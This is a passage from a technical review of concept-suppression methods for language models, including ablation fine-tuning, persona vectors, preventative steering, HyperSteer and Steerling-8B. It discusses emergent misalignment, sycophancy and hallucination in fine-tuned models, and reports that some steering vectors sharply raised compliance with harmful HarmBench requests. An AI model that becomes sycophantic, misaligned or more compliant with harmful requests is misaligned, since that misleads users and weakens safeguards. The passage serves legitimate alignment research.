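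CAFT failed in one case that paired a question about subject-verb agreement with one about pronouns. The researchers struggled to isolate features for these related grammatical concepts. So CAFT can suppress one concept and keep a related one only when the available directions separate the two.

### Extracting persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Extracting one requires only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

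*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows the procedure for sycophancy and hallucination. The model answers a set of questions under pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. An LLM judge scores each answer for the trait and for coherence. Answers that score below 50 for coherence are dropped. Of the rest, those that score at least 50 for the trait form the positive group, and the others form the negative group. The difference between the two groups' means gives one vector per layer.

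In one pair of prompts for evil, *Steering at the Source* (2026) contrasts a request for malice and suffering with a request for ethical, helpful answers. Like the joy vector built against gloomy texts, the resulting vector should push the model towards the opposite trait when subtracted, in this case conspicuous kindness.

CAFT's directions come from the changes that fine-tuning made to a particular model, whereas a persona vector comes from a trait that the developer names in advance. A persona vector therefore doesn't require a first round of fine-tuning, but it won't reveal a trait that nobody suspected.

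### Why adding a trait can lower it

A developer can subtract a persona vector whenever the fine-tuned model runs, which is ordinary negative steering. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards.

A simplified example shows why this can lower the trait. Suppose a model's sycophancy level is 1 and the training answers have a level of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If the added vector already supplies 4, the weights don't need to change the level, and it returns to 1 when the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 6, the steered model starts at 7, so fine-tuning changes the weights to lower the level by 2. Removing the vector then leaves the model at −1, below its original level.

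Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct medical answers, which don't encourage evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Adding the sycophancy or hallucination vector during training lowered the corresponding trait from its original level to about zero. Evil was already near zero and stayed there. MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

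There is also evidence that the intervention has to supply the unwanted trait itself. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the vector with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to show the unwanted trait. They kept the adapter attached but fixed during the main fine-tuning, then discarded it. An adapter of the same size with random weights gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter trained to show an unrelated trait helped in some cases, but suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the matching adapter did.

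### Removing and adding the same direction

Removing a concept during training has similar effects to adding it, which is odd. A commenter on *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (CAFT) raised a possible explanation from the persona-vector paper, which is that a projection of zero isn't necessarily neutral. For example, if ordinary text has an average projection of −4 onto a misalignment direction and harmful text has an average of −1, removing the projection sets both to 0, which is further towards misalignment than either average. In that case, CAFT would be a form of preventative steering, which adds the concept during training.

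The CAFT researchers tested the method's two effects separately. In one variant, they removed the concept's projection from the activations but let gradients through as usual. This worked almost as well as full CAFT on one of their two models. On the other, it didn't reduce misalignment at all, but removing the projection only from the gradients recovered most of CAFT's benefit.

The researchers then added a constant vector along the CAFT directions during training. The vector had to point in opposite directions for the two models, and it had to be about three to five times the average projection to recover most of the effect. This suggests that projection removal steers one model towards misalignment and the other away from it, so the gradient effect is the more plausible cause in the latter. The researchers say they don't know why one effect dominates in each case.

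### Adding during training or subtracting afterwards

Chen and Arditi compared the two uses of a persona vector while teaching the Qwen model 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. They expected this to increase hallucination because new facts, like invented ones, have no basis in what the model learned before. Each method could bring the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100. The table gives results for each method at the steering factor that did so.

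| Training and steering | Steering factor | New facts answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | about 6% | baseline |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 93% | not given as a number |
| Subtracting the vector afterwards | 2.0 | 37% | substantially lower |
| Adding the vector during training | 1.25 | 79% | preserved |

Subtracting the vector after training lost almost two thirds of the 87 points gained in training. A model that has become less likely to state things it has low confidence in will also state fewer recently learned facts. Preventative steering still lost about a sixth of the gain, though Chen and Arditi call its side effects minor.

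Gilligan-Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison using projection removal, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to give subtly bad medical advice. They wanted the model to keep giving such advice on medical questions without becoming misaligned elsewhere. Removing a direction during training lowered the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent, and the score for the medical task rose from 2.28 to 2.85 out of 5. Removing the same direction after training instead lowered the misaligned share to 0.3 per cent, but the task score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions.

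Intervening after training can therefore suppress a trait more, but with larger side effects. In a test on political bias, it again suppressed more, but the side effects were similar. Fine-tuning on mostly right-leaning financial discussions from Reddit raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. Projection removal during training lowered it only to 0.459, and removal afterwards lowered it to 0.416. The scores for financial content were nearly equal, at 0.87 and 0.82.

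Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, got much weaker suppression from preventative steering. They fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait score from between 4 and 34 per cent to between 89 and 100. These are the scores after training with the largest steering factor, 3, and the range of MMLU accuracy across all the factors they tried:

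| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 69.6–70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 58.0–62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 74.7–76.2% |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points for any given model and trait, but most of the trait remained in five of the six cases. Tang and colleagues added the vector at one layer, while Chen and Arditi added vectors at every layer, which may explain part of the difference. Subtraction brought both traits below 6 per cent on all three models. This was an easier test, however, because Tang and colleagues applied subtraction to the original models, which had not been trained on the trait data. They didn't measure MMLU under subtraction, but coherence stayed above 89 per cent except for hallucination on Llama, where it fell to 40 per cent.

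### Effects on other traits

Tang and colleagues report each trait only under its own vector, so their results can't show whether the sycophancy vector, for example, changes hallucination. They did find a large effect on refusal, which they measured by how often each model complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test. With the hallucination vector at full strength during training, compliance fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent on the smaller Qwen model, from 61.0 to 22.0 on Llama and from 91.2 to 6.3 on the larger Qwen. Hallucination itself fell much less than compliance did.

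Part of this may come from undoing damage caused by the training data. Llama's HarmBench rate was 61 per cent after fine-tuning on the hallucination data without steering, compared with 8 per cent for the sycophancy data. A vector that offsets what the model learns from the hallucination data would also offset some of that damage.

The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. Llama's HarmBench rate rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. On the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench rate ended at its starting value, but compliance with the unsafe prompts in another test, XSTest, rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller changes could be noise. MMLU, coherence and the trait score would not have shown any of these changes in refusal.

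A vector for one trait can also partly suppress another after training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty with a vector from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the steering method.

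### Comparisons from 2026

Riché and colleagues criticise tests like the one on insecure code because the model only has to keep its performance on a narrow task. A method that limits all generalisation will look good on such a test, even though developers usually want some of what a model learns to carry over. They therefore trained models on data with two traits that both generalise, such as reckless advice about extreme sports written in French. The goal is for the model to respond in French on other subjects without becoming misaligned.

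Across nine such set-ups, preventative steering was among the best of the older methods. CAFT gave a worse balance on average between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The matching adapters suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than preventative steering did but kept less of the wanted one. The confidence intervals were wide and the ranking changed between set-ups, so these results are only moderate evidence against CAFT.

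Simpler remedies may be enough for emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models learned an average of 93 per cent of the insecure-code task before any misalignment appeared, although the figure ranged from 75 to 100 per cent across seven training runs. Stopping early would then sacrifice less task performance than CAFT did in the table above. This is in some tension with the CAFT researchers' finding that training on less data was a worse option, but the two studies used different models.

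Another remedy is to add ordinary requests with good answers to the fine-tuning data. *ContextLift* (2026) lists this among the most effective defences that preserve the narrow task, and kh4dien and colleagues concede that it would probably beat CAFT on emergent misalignment. They propose CAFT for cases where the developer can't get examples of the right behaviour or can't detect the wrong behaviour by testing. Early stopping doesn't help in the second case either, because someone has to notice when the misalignment starts.

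### Finding the direction first

In the CAFT and persona-vector experiments, suppression in one training setting changed the model's behaviour on very different prompts, but only after the researchers had identified the right direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to avoid the need for human judgement. They fine-tune the model normally and find the largest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix. Then they fine-tune the original model again, removing that pattern from the gradients without editing the activations. On the insecure-code task, the second model gave no misaligned answers but still wrote insecure code in 92.3 per cent of cases.

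The method assumes that the unwanted trait is the most consistent pattern in the data and that the task is varied. This is plausible when malicious intent is common to many kinds of security flaw. In the French sports advice, the most consistent pattern might well be the use of French, and the method would then suppress the trait the developer wanted to keep.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, automate the choice in another way. They compare a misaligned model with the original and look for SAE features whose activity has changed. They keep a feature only if steering with it can make the original model misaligned and, with the opposite sign, make the misaligned model behave better. During a new fine-tuning they add a penalty to the loss. For a feature that rises with misalignment, it is:

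λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is the feature's activity in the model under training, z₀ is its activity in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature above its original level, so the model can still use the concept as much as it did before.

They chose 20 features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on bad financial advice, then blocked the same features while training on six other subjects, including law, health and careers. Emergent misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained tasks fell by 4 per cent. At a similar level of task performance, blocking reduced misalignment more than either preventative steering or steering after training. Blocking features found in one training setting can therefore work in others, at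 least where the data all consist of harmful advice or flawed code and produce the same kind of misalignment.

These results are for a single pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze all the layers after the blocked one, so changes to those layers weren't needed to get around the block. They searched the blocked layer again and found new features that could also control misalignment, and blocking both sets kept the rate lower during long training. Similarly, when Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked a direction found from labelled answers, misalignment rose from 0.6 per cent after one pass to 3.3 per cent after two.

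## Suppressing unseen concepts and sparing related ones

Most of the interventions so far needed training examples or hand-picked features for each concept. That is a lot of work for a developer who wants to control thousands of topics, and it rules out suppressing a new topic at short notice. HyperSteer (2025) instead generates a steering vector from a written description, while Steerling-8B (2026) learns vectors for tens of thousands of named concepts during the model's training.

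### Generating a vector from a description

HyperSteer is a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as parameters for another network. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) built it from a copy of the model they wanted to steer. HyperSteer takes a description of a concept, such as "references to legal terminology", and a small network at the end converts its final activation into a steering vector. HyperSteer then adds this vector to the steered model's activations at one layer.

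The first of three versions reads only the concept's description, so each concept has a single fixed vector. The second also reads the user's request as text. The third reads the steered model's activations on that request through cross-attention, which lets one network use another's activations. In the last two versions, a concept's vector changes with the request.

The training data are about 16,000 descriptions from AxBench's catalogue, each with 72 examples of the same kind as AxBench's positive ones. Training uses the language-modelling objective, but adjusts the hypernetwork that produces the vectors instead of a single vector.

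The table gives AxBench scores at layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models. The seen and unseen sets each have 500 concepts, and both were tested with new instructions. ReFT-r1, the best steering-vector method from the original AxBench study, trains a separate vector for each concept.

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
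| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | not applicable | 0.630 | not applicable |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and request | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

The best version of HyperSteer scored 18 per cent lower on unseen concepts than on seen ones with the 2B model, and 14 per cent lower with the 9B model. The unseen concepts don't seem to be harder, because prompting scored slightly higher on them. HyperSteer still steered towards unseen concepts better than ReFT-r1 steered towards concepts it had been trained on.

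The unseen concepts come from the same catalogue as the training concepts. HyperSteer was trained on 16,000 descriptions, which probably included some similar to an unseen description such as legal terminology. The result is good evidence that HyperSteer can handle new concepts from the same catalogue, but weaker evidence that it can handle other kinds of concepts, such as character traits.

Each tenfold increase in the number of training concepts improved performance on unseen concepts by roughly the same amount. The computation needed to train HyperSteer also fell per concept. Sun and colleagues measured how much it took to match ReFT-r1's loss on ten seen concepts, and fitted a curve to the results. By that curve, HyperSteer starts to need less computation per concept than ReFT-r1 at about 280 concepts, and eventually needs about an eighth as much. Running HyperSteer takes more computation,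 however, because the best version for the 2B model is about as large as that model and has to process every new request.

### No test with a negative factor

Sun and colleagues mention steering models away from harmful responses as an intended use of HyperSteer, but they report no test with a negative factor, and their score rewards answers that include the concept. HyperSteer's success on unseen concepts is therefore evidence only for positive steering. Wu and colleagues did test negative factors, but with RePS, which needs one trained vector per concept.

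HyperSteer's training did not include suppression either. Every training step added a vector to make a concept appear. Sun and colleagues left out AxBench's negative examples, which are answers without the concept, because they were not studying detection.

Negating the vector is easiest to interpret in the version that takes only the description as input, because each concept then has a single direction. That version was also the weakest, scoring 0.373 on unseen concepts for the 2B model, while a simpler generator in AxBench's appendix had scored 0.415. Most of HyperSteer's advantage comes from adapting the vector to the request, which could cause problems when the vector is negated. The training requests were unrelated to the concept, so the vector had to supply all of it. A suppression test uses requests that already lead the model towards the concept. The hypernetwork might therefore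 produce a shorter vector, although the developer needs a strong one to subtract.

Subtracting a concept's vector could also have side effects. In the best version, vectors for different concepts partly pointed in the same direction, which Sun and colleagues attribute to shared prompt templates and language. Subtracting one of them would remove some of what the vectors share along with the concept.

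A developer could instead keep the positive sign and describe the ban, for example as "text that avoids legal terminology". This would also use HyperSteer for something it wasn't trained to do, because its training descriptions were labels of SAE features, which name things present in a text.

### Steerling-8B's named concepts

Steerling-8B is an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs, which announced it in February 2026 in *Steerling-8B*. It starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing strictly from left to right.

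To label the training text, Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents and merged them into 33,732 concepts. Madsen and colleagues give gradient descent, state elections and Mediterranean cuisine as examples. A separate model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of text, marking which concepts appeared in each passage.

Just before the output layer, Steerling-8B rewrites its activation as a sum of three parts. One part consists of the labelled concepts. The second consists of another 101,196 concepts that the model discovered without labels, and the third is a remainder. The output layer is linear, so the logit of a vocabulary entry t is a sum too:

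logit(t) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·Wₜ) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·Wₜ) + r·Wₜ

Here kᵢ is the current strength of labelled concept i, Kᵢ is its vector, and Wₜ is the output layer's vector for t. The second sum covers the discovered concepts in the same way, and r is the remainder. A developer can therefore see how much each concept adds to or subtracts from the score of each word.

Traces of a labelled concept may remain elsewhere in the sum. Information about publishing, for instance, could survive in a discovered concept after a developer had suppressed the labelled one. Madsen and colleagues penalised overlap between labelled and discovered concepts during training, but their measure of that overlap rose from 1.546 to 2.863 during instruction tuning. After instruction tuning, the labelled and discovered concepts together supplied 89 per cent of the total size of the three parts' contributions, and the remainder supplied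 11 per cent.

### How subtraction raises unrelated words

Plain suppression subtracts a multiple of the concept's contribution from each word's logit. At a strength of 1, the logit of a word with a contribution of −2 therefore rises by 2, which is how "problem" and "breakpoints" rose in the publishing example.

At a strength of s, the one-sided correction is:

new logit = old logit − s × max(0, contribution)

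The table applies both rules at strength 1 to an invented vocabulary of three words. The percentages are the resulting probabilities.

| Word | Contribution | Logit at the start | After plain subtraction | After one-sided subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| journal | 3 | 5 (67%) | 2 (4%) | 2 (16%) |
| article | 1 | 4 (24%) | 3 (11%) | 3 (42%) |
| problem | −2 | 3 (9%) | 5 (84%) | 3 (42%) |

Plain subtraction makes "problem" the most likely word by far. With the correction, its logit doesn't change, but its probability still rises from 9 to 42 per cent because the logits of the other two words have fallen. Some increase is unavoidable, since probabilities must add up to 1. The correction only prevents the extra boost that a word gets from pointing away from the concept.

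Plain subtraction also lowers "journal" further, to 4 per cent instead of 16. An evaluation that only counted forbidden words would therefore rate plain subtraction higher, even though it does more damage to the text.

The correction uses the fixed alignment between the concept and each word, regardless of the concept's current strength kᵢ, so "journal" would lose 3 points in advice on keeping a diary as well as in text about publishing. *CASteer* (2025), a method for image generators, subtracts a concept only from the parts of the picture whose activations contain a positive amount of it. In principle, one could apply both limits to a language model, using activations to decide where to act and alignment to decide which words to lower.

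Steerling-8B also has a second suppression step, which the correction doesn't cover. From a chosen layer onwards, the program subtracts the concept's vector from the activations at the positions that are still blank. Because this is ordinary subtraction, it can still raise the logits of words whose vectors point away from the concept. The strength of the subtraction is set by a rule designed around the largest rise that adding the vector could cause in any word's logit. When the vector is subtracted instead, that rule controls the largest fall but not the largest rise.

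### Scores for adding, examples of suppressing

Madsen and colleagues report no suppression or fluency scores for this procedure and illustrate it only with the publishing case. Their steering benchmark covers 72 randomly chosen concepts and measures positive steering. After the second stage of training, the model scored 1.247 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.064 for writing quality.

That second stage included practice at steering because the model had previously responded unreliably, with about a third of the concepts never becoming active at any strength. During four short phases, training added concept vectors to the activations and rewarded the model for activating the concept and writing words associated with it. The practice was all in the positive direction, so suppression, as with RePS, relies on an edit that the model did not encounter in training.

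Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, again adding the concepts rather than suppressing them. The concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371. The same prompts would be useless for testing suppression, because the unsteered model hardly ever mentioned the concepts.

For suppression, Nguyen presents one prompt, from a tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit, and gives no score. Nguyen also uses a different method here, deleting the contribution of the "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" concept at the concept layer, which resembles clamping an SAE feature to zero. This deletion should not affect text where the concept is inactive. But in the biology experiments, setting a single feature to zero had no noticeable effect on the model's answer.

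Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the rate of harmful answers fell from 80 to 29 per cent on prompts that asked for harmful content, such as instructions for weapons. This figure covers suppression combined with another technique, which replaces the concept activity caused by the prompt with the activity of the sentence "I cannot help with that", so it isn't possible to tell how much suppression contributed. The post gives no results for harmless requests, and the model may also have refused more of those.

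Even a good suppression score would not have shown that the method works on unseen concepts, because training used labelled passages for every named concept. Guide Labs fixed the list of concepts before training, and a topic missing from it has no vector of its own. A developer might approximate a new topic by using the program to add the vectors of several concepts, but Madsen and colleagues don't test this. The discovered concepts had no labels, so they come closer to being unseen, but somebody has to find the right one and work out what it represents.

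### Wanted and unwanted spread

Suppression should reach some related concepts and spare others, as with kittens and dogs in the earlier example. If the target is babies, suppression should also cover synonyms and translations, such as "infant" and the French "bébé". Toddlers and teenagers are siblings of the concept (other members of the same broader category), so suppression should normally spare them.

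Broader categories are harder to classify as concepts to suppress or spare. Suppressing animals should suppress dogs, but suppressing dogs should leave the model able to discuss animals. Subtracting a fixed steering vector does not easily produce this asymmetry. Suppose the vectors for dogs and animals both have length 1, and each has a projection of 0.6 onto the other. Subtracting 5 times the dog vector from the model's activation lowers its projection onto the animal vector by 3, and subtracting 5 times the animal vector lowers its projection onto the dog vector by the same amount. Later layers could still respond differently to the two edits, so the outcome has to be measured.

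Few published studies appear to measure these effects under negative steering. CRISP's results on harmless biology are the closest so far, but CRISP was trained on text that it had to preserve. HyperSteer works from a one-line description, which includes no such guidance about what to spare.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a small example of a related concept surviving suppression. The researchers removed groups of features that represented single concepts, such as a country, or relations, such as a country's currency. When they removed the group for a word's first letter, the model could still extract other letters from the word. They suggest that the group is specific to first letters, or that a more general representation of letters remains. In the second case, suppression would be less effective because the model could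 still draw on the general representation.

A study of positive steering offers a better design for measuring effects on siblings. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) examines a model in which a router sends each token through a few of many small networks, called experts. The researchers promoted the experts associated with each of nine concepts in turn, and each time measured the effect on the words of all nine. For the two concepts that responded most strongly, steering mainly raised the concept's own words. The effects were less specific for weaker concepts, and the similarity between two concepts' routes did not predict how much promoting one affected the other. If the same is true of suppression, developers can't identify the siblings at risk just by comparing internal representations.

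In the same study, steering only the experts shared by a concept's English and Chinese words had an effect of 2 to 4 times, compared with 17 to 28 times for steering the whole middle of the model. An edit limited to the experts that two languages share may therefore be weak in both.

The concepts discovered in Steerling-8B suggest that how far suppression spreads will depend on how a particular model divides up its subject matter. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model learned one concept for "you" across six languages, but separate ones for digits and spelled-out numbers. Suppressing the "you" concept might therefore work in all six languages, while suppressing the one for digits might leave "twenty-five" unaffected.

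Users may also choose a concept broader than the problem. When Steerling-8B described a computer scientist as a man, Guide Labs suppressed "Person-Role Nouns", and the new description was gender-neutral. The label covers much more than gender, and one example can't show what else the model would stop saying.

Prompts that ban a concept have a different weakness, because their effect spreads too little. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the slight drift towards a banned concept also occurred when the instruction described the concept without naming it. The drift was stronger for "knife", "password" and "self-harm" than for other concepts.

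A threshold might help to spare siblings. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes suppression that starts only when the alignment between an activation and the concept passes a chosen level, and grows stronger as the alignment rises. If text about infants had an alignment of 0.8 with the baby vector and text about toddlers had 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 would separate them. A threshold would fail wherever a sibling is better aligned with the vector than a synonym or translation is, which is plausible for translations.

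### A test that would measure both

A useful test would fix four groups of requests for each target before any steering: requests about the target itself, its synonyms and translations, its siblings, and an unrelated subject. The requests need to reliably get the model to discuss their subjects. An LLM judge would then decide whether each answer discussed the requested subject, and would score relevance and fluency separately.

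Here are invented results for two vectors that suppress "baby" equally well. The figures are the share of answers that discuss the requested subject.

| Subject of the request | Wanted result | No steering | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | Fall | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Infant, bébé | Fall | 90% | 20% | 70% |
| Toddler, teenager | No change | 90% | 85% | 40% |
| Bicycle | No change | 90% | 88% | 89% |

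The two vectors suppress the target equally, so testing the target alone would not distinguish them. Dividing each group's fall by the target's fall shows how they differ. With vector A, synonyms and translations fall 88 per cent as much as the target, while siblings fall 6 per cent as much. For vector B, the figures are 25 and 63 per cent. The bicycle row checks for general damage, which could otherwise be mistaken for spread to siblings.

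Stronger steering will usually increase both kinds of spread, so the comparison should use steering factors that suppress the target by the same amount. The researchers would have to choose these factors using a separate set of requests. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 80 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would need about 200 answers with steering and 200 without. These should cover many targets, because 200 answers about babies are weak evidence about churches or casinos.

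The same requests could fill the gap in the HyperSteer results. Researchers could apply negative factors to the vectors for seen and unseen concepts, with a ban in the system prompt as a baseline. For Steerling-8B, testing unseen concepts would mean withholding some labels during training. This would not require retraining the full model, since Madsen and colleagues ran their design experiments on versions with about 1 billion parameters. After training, researchers could check whether a discovered concept had taken the place of a missing label, and whether suppressing that concept also affected its synonyms and siblings.
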